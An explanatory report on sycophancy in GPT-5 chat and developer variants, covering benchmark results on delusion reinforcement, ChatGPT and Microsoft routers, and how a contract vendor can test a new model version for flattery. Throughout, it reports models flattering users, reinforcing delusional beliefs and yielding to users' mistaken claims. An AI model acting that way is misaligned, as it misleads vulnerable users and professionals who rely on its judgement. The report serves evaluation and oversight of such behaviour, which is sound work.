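The results for GPT-5's two variants are less reassuring on Spiral-Bench, an independent benchmark that AI researcher Sam Paech built to measure how readily a model encourages delusions. Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting and easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then judges every reply, adding points for disagreement, calming the user down or recommending help, and deducting them for flattery, escalation or dangerous advice. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported the first results. GPT-5 scored highest with 87 out of 100, o3 also scored above 86, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lowest with 22.4.

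The Decoder's article gives no separate score for the chat variant and does not identify which version scored 87 points. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues re-examined Paech's mid-August results for gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 of the 30 prompts and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. A model like that could hardly have come top of the benchmark, so the 87 points probably belong to the developer model.

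If so, the two variants differed greatly within weeks of launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's gap of 0.012. Differences between the tests may explain part of the discrepancy. OpenAI scored replies to fixed messages, while Spiral-Bench lets a conversation drift for 20 turns with a user who wants to be led. GPT-5 may also have favoured answers that resembled its own. The chat model may also have changed between the tests. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it friendlier, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training for warmth made models more likely to accept a user's false beliefs.

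When Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest again in early October, the result had reversed, and the model now showed more protective behaviour than harmful by a similarly wide margin. The figures for chatgpt-4o-latest had barely changed. OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the gpt-5-chat-latest alias, since OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers to a version called gpt-5-instant-oct3. If a vendor had tested the alias in August, the results would have been badly out of date by October.

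### The same chat model in ChatGPT and the API

Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment compared ChatGPT with the API, but both sides used a chat variant, because they called chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest through the API. The experiment is therefore better suited to measuring the effect of everything that surrounds a model in ChatGPT, including its system prompt, than to comparing chat and API variants.

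They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns in each of four conditions, again with Kimi K2 as the user. In ChatGPT, research assistants pasted the messages in by hand, using temporary chats so that earlier conversations had no influence. Two people graded each reply, rating the strength of every instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

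| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Pushing back | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.16) | 0.63 (0.18) |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |
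| All harmful behaviour | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| All protective behaviour | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |

GPT-4o showed 72% more harmful behaviour through the API than in ChatGPT, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. Most of the gap came from reinforcing delusions. The difference in sycophancy, which the graders defined mainly as open praise, was well within the noise. For GPT-5, the sycophancy scores were nearly identical, and the difference in harmful behaviour was too small to support a conclusion.

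Running inside ChatGPT therefore seems to have made GPT-4o safer but not noticeably less flattering. Kirgis and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but they list the system prompt, safety filters, access to tools and differences in the model itself as possibilities. OpenAI had also announced that it might send sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, so another model may have written some of the "GPT-4o" answers in ChatGPT. The gap between ChatGPT and the API was widest early in conversations and had disappeared after about 15 turns. A system prompt whose influence fades as a conversation grows could explain this, but the pattern doesn't prove it.

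This is a problem for any study that compares the ChatGPT product with a developer model on the API and attributes the difference to training. It is also a risk for developers who call a chat alias, because with GPT-4o they got the same tone as ChatGPT's users but fewer of the protections.

The experiment has clear weaknesses as a measure of sycophancy. Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, and the prompts dealt mostly with mania and conspiracy theories. The two human graders also often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.21 between their scores. The experiment still found a drop in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5, as OpenAI did. In ChatGPT, it fell by about half, less than the 69% to 75% that OpenAI reported, and GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance per reply.

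### Which variant people prefer

GPT-5's variants differ most clearly in how much people like them. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs *SEAL Showdown*, a ranking in which people compare two answers during their own conversations. The results include both gpt-5-chat and the developer model at three levels of reasoning. The overall ranking below adjusts for style. The other two columns come from a separate ranking of fewer models.

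| Model | All prompts (22 entries) | Coding prompts (18 entries) | Other prompts (18 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| gpt-5, low reasoning | 14th | 8th | 10th |
| gpt-5, medium reasoning | 19th | 16th | 14th |
| gpt-5, high reasoning | 21st | 18th | 17th |

These votes measure user approval. If the developer had trained both variants heavily on the same approval data, both would probably have ranked well, so gpt-5's low rank suggests that much of what made gpt-5-chat popular was specific to that variant. This is some of the better evidence for insulation, although people may have preferred gpt-5-chat because it was clearer or faster, not because it was more sycophantic.

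Reasoning explains part of the gap. The developer model dropped seven places as its reasoning increased from low to high. Scale AI also ranked five Anthropic models with extended reasoning on and off, and they ranked three to seven places lower with it on. By comparison, gpt-5 at low reasoning was 13 places below gpt-5-chat. Places in a ranking are an uneven measure, and the effect of reasoning may vary between companies' models, but the chat variant probably has an advantage in tuning as well.

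The gap was smaller for coding, where gpt-5-chat came fourth and gpt-5 at low reasoning came eighth. Scale AI cautions that coding questions in a chat window may not resemble the work gpt-5 was optimised for. It also asked annotators to write prompts to compare models, and gpt-5 lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 opponents. The chat variant was not one of them, so that experiment does not provide another comparison between chat and API models.

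GPT-4.1, a model built for developers, came eighth overall, well ahead of gpt-5, and was one of the two models in which Bowman and colleagues most often found extreme sycophancy. A developer model can evidently be one that people enjoy talking to, with some of the same risks as a chat model.

### Later GPT-5 models and GPT-6

Evidence on newer pairs is thin. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 covers both the chat model, Instant, and the reasoning model, Thinking, but has no section on sycophancy. The closest measure is emotional reliance, which concerns users becoming dependent on the model. OpenAI reports that both models improved on it over their GPT-5.1 predecessors. Thinking also improved on jailbreaks, but Instant got worse.

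Instant also became more willing to write sexual text, and OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT to limit this. OpenAI does not mention adding them to the API, where developers could call the same chat model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the chat model's safety scores only with those of earlier Instant models. The emotional reliance score, where higher is better, fell from 0.995 to 0.963, a change that OpenAI found was not statistically significant. The card does compare Instant with GPT-5.5 Thinking on cybersecurity tests, where Instant did worse even with its reasoning set to the maximum, which suggests that the two models differ in more than how long they think. ChatGPT now runs Instant with a little reasoning, so a tester could set both models to the same low reasoning level and remove much of the confusion that affected the GPT-5 scores.

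GPT-5.6 Sol offered an even better opportunity for a side-by-side test, because everyday chats used an August version while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives safety scores for the August version at its lowest reasoning setting, alongside those of earlier chat models, but leaves out the July version. On emotional reliance, the August version scored 0.961, against 0.989 for the chat model it replaced. On self-harm, it scored 0.901 against 0.967, a statistically significant decline, although OpenAI did not see more bad responses in its online tests. Without scores for the July version, we can't tell whether tuning for chat caused either result.

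A reader can't fill the gap with a figure from another card either. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, and GPT-5.3 Instant's score on the simulated self-harm conversations fell from 0.924 in the May card to 0.816 in the August one. That drop is larger than most of the differences between variants.

No sycophancy scores covering both variants have turned up for GPT-6 or for any GPT-5 model after the first. That includes the two versions of GPT-6.2 Sol, which would be a particularly good test because OpenAI built the chat version directly on the professional one.

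## How routers choose a model, and what they are trained to favour

GPT-5's reasoning model was more accurate than its fast model, but ChatGPT users who left the choice to the router got the extra accuracy only when it picked the reasoning model. If the router learns to pick the model that people like better, engagement tuning can therefore affect the answers a professional gets without changing either model's weights.

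### What the GPT-5 router learned from

According to OpenAI, the router sent each request to the fast model or the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and any explicit sign of what the user wanted, such as the phrase "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the two models took over.

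A router would probably send a request to review a 40-page contract to the reasoning model because the task looks complex. But if it judged each message separately, it might send a follow-up such as "so the delay clause is fine?" to the fast model because the question looks easy, even though an honest answer depends on the same 40 pages.

OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Switches and preferences both reflect what users liked, so approval could shape the router as well as the models. OpenAI gave these signals as examples, so there may be others, but it did not mention return visits or daily active users. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it ranks ChatGPT's plugins partly by whether people keep using them, but that announcement did not concern the choice of model.

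Users' switches between models are useful evidence of whether the router chose well. Someone who moves from the fast model to the reasoning model probably found the answer too shallow, and someone who moves the other way probably got tired of waiting. But people only switch when they notice a problem. A purchasing manager who is told that a weak clause is solid has no reason to try another model. At launch, this evidence also came only from paying users, because only they had a menu for choosing a model, according to OpenAI's release notes.

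OpenAI has not explained how it measures correctness. Correctness is easiest to measure on questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems. Contract reviews rarely have one, so for work like the manager's, the router may have to learn mostly from users' reactions.

### An illustrative scoring rule

OpenAI has not published the rule that combines these signals. A simple invented version would give each model a score for each prompt:

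score = w × preference + (1 − w) × correctness

Here, preference is the predicted share of users who would choose that model's answer over the other's, and correctness is the predicted chance that the answer is right. The weight w ranges from 0 (only correctness counts) to 1 (only preference counts).

Suppose that for the manager's contract the fast model would get 0.56 for preference and 0.70 for correctness, while the reasoning model would get 0.44 and 0.85. The fast model wins when its advantage in preference outweighs its disadvantage in correctness:

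0.12w > 0.15(1 − w), so w > 0.15 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.56

Reasoning also costs more and takes longer. If the developer subtracts 0.05 from the reasoning model's score to account for this, the fast model scores higher once w exceeds about 0.37.

| Weight on preference (w) | Fast model | Reasoning model | Reasoning model after subtracting 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.658 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.595 |
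| 0.7 | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.513 |

Delay may count twice in a rule like this, since people who had to wait for an answer may already have marked it down.

A router trained only on correctness would send almost every request to the reasoning model, even one for a pancake recipe, and users would wait for answers that were no better. Training on user preferences as well helps avoid this, and it also captures qualities that a correctness score misses, such as readability.

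People may prefer the fast model mainly for its speed rather than for flattery. In OpenAI's tests, the two GPT-5 models differed far more on difficult health questions than in sycophancy, so if a router sent a manager's contract to the wrong model, the manager was probably more likely to get a careless review than a flattering one.

Scale AI's voters ranked gpt-5-chat above the developer model, even for coding, so a router that picked the model most likely to win such votes would send most requests to the chat variant. A separate developer model would make little difference to software that used such a router, because the router would seldom choose it.

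### Complaints about the launch

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed bugs in the router and brought back GPT-4o within days of the launch, after an outcry from users. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab studies routing, told the magazine he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models. If he was right, a single contract review could have combined output from a more thorough model and a less thorough one.

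OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", though Altman expected most to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. A professional could avoid the router by choosing a mode manually, if they knew that a contract needed the slower model.

### Sensitive conversations

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also began using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that reasoning helps a model follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around its safety rules.

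This routing could send users to a model that OpenAI thought was safer, even if they liked it less. A developer can therefore design a router to override users' preferences as easily as to satisfy them.

The arrangement ended on 3 October 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, with guidance from mental health experts. OpenAI said the model now handled sensitive conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. From then on, if a user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, the router sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answered sooner.

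OpenAI gave no figures for this claim in its release notes. Kirgis and colleagues' retest in early October supports the claim that Instant had improved. They did not compare it with the reasoning model, so their result does not show that Instant had caught up.

Safety routing overrode some users' choice of model. Someone who had picked GPT-4o could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's remedy was to have ChatGPT name the active model when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a change. The Decoder later described routing in general as a sore spot for OpenAI, partly because many users found it opaque.

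### The December 2025 withdrawal

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. WIRED reported the change, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarised WIRED's findings.

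The router had made reasoning much more common. Soon after the launch, Altman said use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. One person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had hurt the number of daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question.

OpenAI explained that feedback from Free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat experience. It said it might restore the router for free users once the technology improved.

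WIRED's source attributed the withdrawal to daily user numbers, while OpenAI attributed it to user approval. Either explanation would make it engagement tuning through routing instead of training. The evidence for approval is stronger because it comes from the company. The claim about daily users rests on one unnamed person, though it fits the growth target in the memo Turley had shared with staff in October.

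Cost could also explain why OpenAI removed the router. The Decoder pointed out that reasoning models are more expensive to run, so removing the router would have saved money even if no one had complained. All three motives may have played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

The Decoder thought OpenAI should have taught people to expect slower answers. It also criticised the "Answer now" button, which cuts a model's reasoning short, saying it made sense only for engagement metrics. That goes too far, since someone in a hurry may reasonably accept a rougher answer. But the manager notices a two-minute wait at once, and may not notice for months that advice about the liability cap is missing.

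The withdrawal may have affected later training too. If almost all free users get their answers from Instant, almost all of their thumbs-up clicks are for Instant's answers, and OpenAI learns little about how those users would have rated a more careful model.

The Decoder also noted that free users lost the routing that sent distressed conversations to models designed to handle them. But Auto had been sending those conversations to Instant since October. Unless OpenAI had changed this again by December, most free users in distress would have got an Instant model with or without that routing, so the October decision probably mattered more for them.

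OpenAI justified ending the safety routing by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks than the previous Instant model. The system card supports this only in part, since the new model had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. But to justify the change, OpenAI would need to show that Instant did as well as the reasoning model that might otherwise have answered.

### How long a model reasons

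User preferences also affected how long the reasoning model spent on a response once someone had chosen it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to the Standard setting on 3 February after further testing.

The January change also mistakenly shortened reasoning on the Extended setting, and OpenAI corrected this on 4 February. For 25 days, a lawyer who chose Extended for a difficult contract would have got less reasoning than OpenAI intended, even though the setting's name had not changed.

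OpenAI described these adjustments as part of continuing experiments to balance quality against speed. The aim is reasonable, but if the experiments measure how people react to a response, they have the same weakness as the router's training. A faster answer with a mistake the user doesn't notice will look like an improvement.

### What routing ChatGPT uses now

OpenAI moved gradually from automatic routing towards manual choice. It kept Auto when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, IT Brief New Zealand reported. By March 2026, users who wanted Auto had to turn it on in a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder. With GPT-5.5, Instant could itself switch to Thinking for a harder task. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show the extra reasoning when it was brief.

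For a time, OpenAI also gave administrators of Enterprise workspaces a setting that sent Auto's reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini model, which used no credits. An employee who selected Auto to work on a contract could then get the smaller model because someone else in the company had decided to save money.

By late November 2026, routing depended on the subscription. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

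| Plan | How ChatGPT decides whether to reason longer |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects "Think"; GPT-5.6 Luna answers either way |
| Plus and Pro | The user picks a thinking level; the web version has no setting for automatic reasoning |
| Business | ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected; a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user picks a level; Instant no longer moves to a higher one by itself, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |

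OpenAI says older models in Enterprise and Edu workspaces may still redirect requests automatically for safety or for personal finance features.

More significantly, most thinking levels now use the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one, and in the Chat tab it has largely done so. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 powers every level from Instant to Extra High where it is available. Only the Pro level uses a different model, GPT-6 Pro.

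This makes ChatGPT more predictable, but professionals lose a benefit of the GPT-5 router, which in August 2025 could send a hard question in ChatGPT to the same reasoning model that developers got through the API. In November 2026, a hard question in the Chat tab gets more reasoning, but apparently from the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI optimised for everyday conversation. If that version flatters people more than GPT-6.2 Sol does, moving the slider to Extra High might help only as far as longer reasoning reduces flattery.

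ChatGPT may still switch to another available model when someone reaches a usage limit on reasoning. On the $200 Pro plan, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level once the weekly allowance runs out. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Voice has also been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra since September 2026 when it needs to search or reason through a harder question.

### Microsoft's router for business software

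API requests bypass ChatGPT's router, but companies can buy a router for their own software. Microsoft says it previewed one in May 2025, added the GPT-5 models in August and made it generally available in November. A contract tool that uses this router sends every request to a single address in Microsoft's Foundry service, and the router forwards it to one of many models.

The router reads the developer's instructions, the user's message, the available tools and the earlier conversation, then estimates which model would answer best. Microsoft explains that in a long conversation, the latest message is the most informative for this decision. The manager's short follow-up about the delay clause could therefore go to a weaker model than the original contract did.

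Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft has published an outline of its decision rule:

choose the cheapest model whose predicted quality is at least (1 − d) × the best predicted quality

Microsoft's example values for d are about 0.01 to 0.02 in the default "Balanced" mode and about 0.05 to 0.06 in "Cost" mode. "Quality" mode selects the best model regardless of cost.

Suppose three models have predicted quality scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86 for the manager's contract, and cost 10 cents, 4 cents and 1 cent. In Balanced mode, with d at 0.02, the cut-off is 0.882, so the router picks the 4-cent model. In Cost mode, with d at 0.06, the cut-off is about 0.846, so it picks the 1-cent model. In Quality mode, it picks the 10-cent model.

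The rule has no term for approval or usage, which is encouraging, but its effect depends on what "quality" means. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples, including question answering, coding, mathematics and conversation, but does not explain how it judged which answers were best. If it used people's preferences, approval could influence the router through the quality score. A router that learned quality from votes like Scale AI's would rate gpt-5-chat above gpt-5. Quality mode, which Microsoft recommends for legal review, could then favour the chat variant.

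There is no evidence that Microsoft trained its router on votes of that kind. Customers could check for a bias by testing the router on their own work, which Microsoft advises them to do before relying on it. Microsoft suggests having another AI model score at least 100 answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. This would reveal many bad reviews, but it would not reveal sycophancy if the users in the test set never express a mistaken opinion.

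### Chat variants in Microsoft's pool

For about a year, Microsoft's router could choose chat variants for business software.

| Router version and date | Chat variants it could choose |
|---|---|
| Version of May 2025 | None |
| Version of August 2025 | gpt-5-chat |
| Version of November 2025, as of June 2026 | gpt-5-chat, gpt-5.2-chat, gpt-5.3-chat |
| Version of November 2025, as of November 2026 | None with "chat" in its name |

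In June 2026, the router's pool of 28 models included the three chat variants. A vendor that deployed the router with its default settings could have had some of its contracts reviewed by a model that OpenAI had tuned for ChatGPT. The vendor could have found this out by checking the model name included in each response.

Developers who customised their deployment might have included a chat variant by accident if they copied Microsoft's sample request for restricting the router unchanged. The sample listed only three models, one of which was gpt-5.2-chat. Another was Llama 4 Maverick, a separate chat-optimised version of which had won many votes on LMArena.

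Microsoft removed the chat variants from the pool in the summer of 2026 because they had reached end of life, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Concerns about flattery were not the reason. The same update added the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8.

Customers with default settings got the new model pool without redeploying. Sanjeev Jagtap, who announced the update for Microsoft, presented this as a benefit. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer, told InfoQ that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." A new model can change an application's style, refusals and mistakes even though its code still works. The router's version name, 2025-11-18, looks like a snapshot's, but Microsoft adds and removes models without changing it. For customers on default settings, the name therefore works more like a moving alias.

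By November 2026, the pool for Microsoft's *model-router* had grown to 43 models, each listed by name and version. None of the names includes "chat", but some of the models may have had approval training. The list still includes gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which had such training if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right about GPT-4o.

### How an administrator can exclude a model

A developer can exclude models by selecting "Route to a subset of models" and ticking only the acceptable ones. Models that Microsoft adds later stay out until the developer includes them. If a chosen model fails, the router tries another from the subset, so an outage doesn't send contracts to an unapproved model. This requires at least two models in the subset. A vendor that needs the same model to answer every time should call that model directly, as Microsoft recommends.

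Developers can change their own subsets, so a company that wants a firm rule has to set it centrally. Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* describes how an administrator can approve models by publisher or by individual identifier. Developers still see unapproved models in the list but can't select them, and Azure rejects any router deployment that includes one.

Approving models by publisher would not separate chat and API variants. When gpt-5 and gpt-5-chat were both in the pool, approving OpenAI would have let in both, so an administrator who wanted only gpt-5 would have had to approve it by its identifier.

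A new policy also does not fix existing routers. Azure can take up to 24 hours to flag a deployment that breaks the policy, and someone then has to remove the disallowed model from the subset or delete the deployment.

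## Which model a professional user receives, and how to check

Even if an administrator keeps every chat variant out of a company's software, employees may still use one in ChatGPT. A purchasing manager may get a different model depending on whether they paste a contract into the company's ChatGPT subscription, ask an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, or use contract software that calls a pinned snapshot or a moving alias.

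| Access | Model that answers | What can change without the customer's action |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, Chat tab | ChatGPT's chat variant (GPT-6.2 in late November 2026) | The model behind each thinking level, the system prompt, and how long the model reasons |
| ChatGPT Business or Enterprise, Work tab | A general model, such as GPT-6.2 Sol | The models on offer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot or Copilot Studio | A model chosen by Microsoft or by whoever built the agent | The default model, the fallback model, and the automatic choice between fast and reasoning models |
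| Software that calls a pinned snapshot | The named version | The systems around the model and, eventually, whether it is available at all |
| Software that calls chat-latest | ChatGPT's current chat variant | The whole model |

### Business and Enterprise subscriptions

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI updated chat-latest and described it as "the latest model available in ChatGPT for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users". According to OpenAI's release notes for the same day, all four plans used GPT-6 Sol in the Chat tab, while the Free and Go plans used the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A law firm with an Enterprise workspace therefore used the same Chat model as a student with a Plus account. The models in Work and Codex did not change.

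A vendor that followed OpenAI's advice for production software would build its contract reviewer on a general model. The manager using the Chat tab would get the model OpenAI had advised the vendor against, and could not pin a version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns that the model behind the Instant setting can change as newer models roll out.

Enterprise customers get extra controls. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), administrators can set the starting model and reasoning level for Chat, allow or block models by role, and look up which models an employee can use. They can also write the instructions for @ChatGPT, an assistant that answers inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. The notes don't describe any chat model or system prompt that OpenAI tuned for businesses.

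The access controls don't fully separate the variants either. When GPT-6 reached the Chat tab in October, OpenAI put it under the existing GPT-6 Sol access setting and gave administrators no new preview period. GPT-6 Sol had been available in Work and Codex since September, so an administrator who had approved it there had apparently approved GPT-6 in Chat too. An employee with several roles can use a model if any one of those roles allows it, so blocking the model for one role may have no effect.

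Business customers have sometimes kept access to an older model for longer than consumers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions. A company that had built its contract reviewer as a custom GPT would have kept GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic than its successor in OpenAI's tests, for seven more weeks. OpenAI then automatically moved custom GPTs to the closest newer model.

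OpenAI's *Models* (2025), a guide for workplace users, also recommends starting with fast, non-reasoning models for most workplace needs, including drafting documents and summarising information. The guide describes the models of August 2025, when ChatGPT's non-reasoning model was the chat variant.

Chat variants have continued to improve in factual accuracy. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats* reports an internal OpenAI test on financial, medical and legal prompts. The August 2026 chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The test did not cover sycophancy.

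An employee who wants the general model can switch to the Work tab, which is on by default in Enterprise workspaces. A Business customer can also build a workspace agent, an assistant that carries out a repeatable task for a team. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), builders could choose GPT-5.5 for these agents and set its reasoning effort from May 2026. GPT-5.5 was then the model OpenAI recommended for production software.

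Defaults can change in the Work tab as well. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, it told Plus and Pro users that one of their default settings might now use Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Enterprise and Edu workspaces kept their existing defaults.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio

Many professionals use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. In both products, Microsoft makes some of the decisions about which model answers.

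GPT-5 became the default in Microsoft 365 Copilot in the autumn of 2025. Users could switch it off at first, but Microsoft planned to remove that option once the rollout reached its second phase, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB. In December, according to Microsoft's *MC1192003* (2025), users got a choice of three modes: Auto, Quick response and Think deeper. Auto, the default, let Copilot decide how long to think.

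Microsoft then moved declarative agents, which are customised assistants inside Copilot, to GPT-5.1 between mid-December and mid-January. According to the notice, which PUPUWEB also reposted, the system would select either a fast "chat" model or a reasoning model based on the user's prompt. Administrators did not need to do anything, so a company's contract assistant could have changed models over the Christmas holidays without anyone there being involved.

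That fast model was probably related to ChatGPT's. Microsoft's announcement showed GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.1 Reasoning as separate choices in Copilot Studio, and OpenAI was then selling gpt-5.1-chat-latest alongside gpt-5.1. But models with matching names can have different weights. Microsoft also listed "agent-specific fine tuning" among the improvements that Copilot Studio adds to a model, and such training could make an agent more or less sycophantic.

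Microsoft presented GPT-5.1 in Copilot Studio as experimental and advised against using it in production. The default was an older model. It was GPT-4o when Microsoft added Anthropic's models, and later GPT-4.1, according to the unsigned news item *Copilot Studio shifts to GPT-4.1 by default*. GPT-4.1 was among the worst models for extreme sycophancy in Bowman and colleagues' tests, although it is not a chat variant.

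An agent's builder can choose a model other than the default, but the agent may not keep using it. Microsoft explained in its 2025 guidance that it upgrades the default periodically, that agents switch to the default if their chosen model is turned off or unavailable, and that a retired default remains usable for at most one month. Suppose a company had picked Claude for its contract agent because Claude did best in its tests. If an administrator later disabled Anthropic's models for an unrelated reason, the agent would have switched automatically to GPT-4o, the default at the time.

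These arrangements date from 2025, and the model names have probably changed since. An administrator can find the current ones in the agent's settings, and should look up the fallback model as well as the selected one.

Users can't always tell which company's assistant is answering from the program they are working in. Two colleagues asking about the same clause in Microsoft Word could be using different assistants, one from Microsoft and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI has offered a ChatGPT sidebar for Word since September 2026. It planned to switch the sidebar on by default for Enterprise workspaces from 1 October, although the customer's Microsoft 365 administrator also has to allow it.

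### The limits of pinning

Of the routes in the table, the weights stay fixed only when software calls a pinned snapshot. But pinning also preserves the effects of any earlier approval training and excludes later fixes, such as the reduction in sycophancy that came with GPT-5.

The vendor also has to make sure that the model name it uses refers to a fixed snapshot. An undated name can be repointed to a newer version even if it doesn't contain "latest". In January 2026 OpenAI did this with several undated names for audio models, including gpt-realtime-mini, and told customers who needed the old versions to use their dated names. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol under undated names, but it has not announced repointing either of them.

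When OpenAI retires a snapshot, the vendor has to move to a newer model, and the default settings may change along with the weights. GPT-5 defaulted to medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 to none, and GPT-5.5 to medium again. A vendor that changed only the model name in its code from gpt-5 to gpt-5.1 would have switched off reasoning. If the new reviewer then agreed with managers more often, the vendor might blame the model's training when the cause was this setting. Specifying the reasoning effort in every request avoids this problem.

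### Testing for flattery

A customer can measure whether a new version of a model gives in to users' mistakes more than the old one did, even though it can't inspect the model's training. Suppose a vendor that uses the model runs 200 contracts, each with one known flaw, through both versions, once with a remark that the flawed clause looks solid and once without it. All 400 requests per version use the same instructions and reasoning effort. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each answer marks whether it mentions the flaw. The results below are invented.

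| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed without the remark | 10 (5%) | 14 (7%) |
| Flaws missed after the remark | 20 (10%) | 34 (17%) |
| Increase caused by the remark | 5 points | 10 points |

Both versions reviewed the same contracts, so the vendor can compare their results on each one. Suppose that after the manager's remark, both versions missed the flaw in 12 contracts, only the old version missed it in 8, and only the new version missed it in 22. If the versions were equally good, the 30 contracts that only one version missed would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 22 would happen only about 1.6% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The result is good evidence that the new version does worse when a manager says the clause is fine.

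The evidence that the new version is more sycophantic is weaker. The effect of the remark grew from 5 points to 10, but with 200 contracts the 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from about −1 to 11 points. This interval assumes that, without the remark, the old version alone missed the flaw in 4 contracts and the new version alone missed it in 8, and that the two comparisons are independent. Some of the extra misses may come from poorer reading rather than sycophancy. A vendor deciding whether to upgrade may not need to know the cause, because the manager loses the protection either way.

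The vendor should work out beforehand how small a change its test could catch. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a good approximation is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of contracts on which the versions disagree ÷ number of contracts)

In the example, the versions disagree on 15% of contracts after the remark, so a buyer who tests 200 contracts can detect a difference of about 8 percentage points or more. Testing 1,000 contracts lowers that threshold to 3.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,000. A change in sycophancy itself is harder to detect because measuring it combines two comparisons. With 200 contracts, the smallest detectable change is about 9 points. Few buyers could detect a gap as small as the one OpenAI reported between GPT-5's two variants.

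Running the old version twice is also worthwhile. If the two runs give different results on 12% of contracts, most of the disagreement between the old and new versions is random variation.

The set should also include contracts whose clauses are solid. Otherwise a model that objects to everything would get a perfect score, and the vendor would use it to replace the model that flatters managers. Managers would then learn to ignore its objections.

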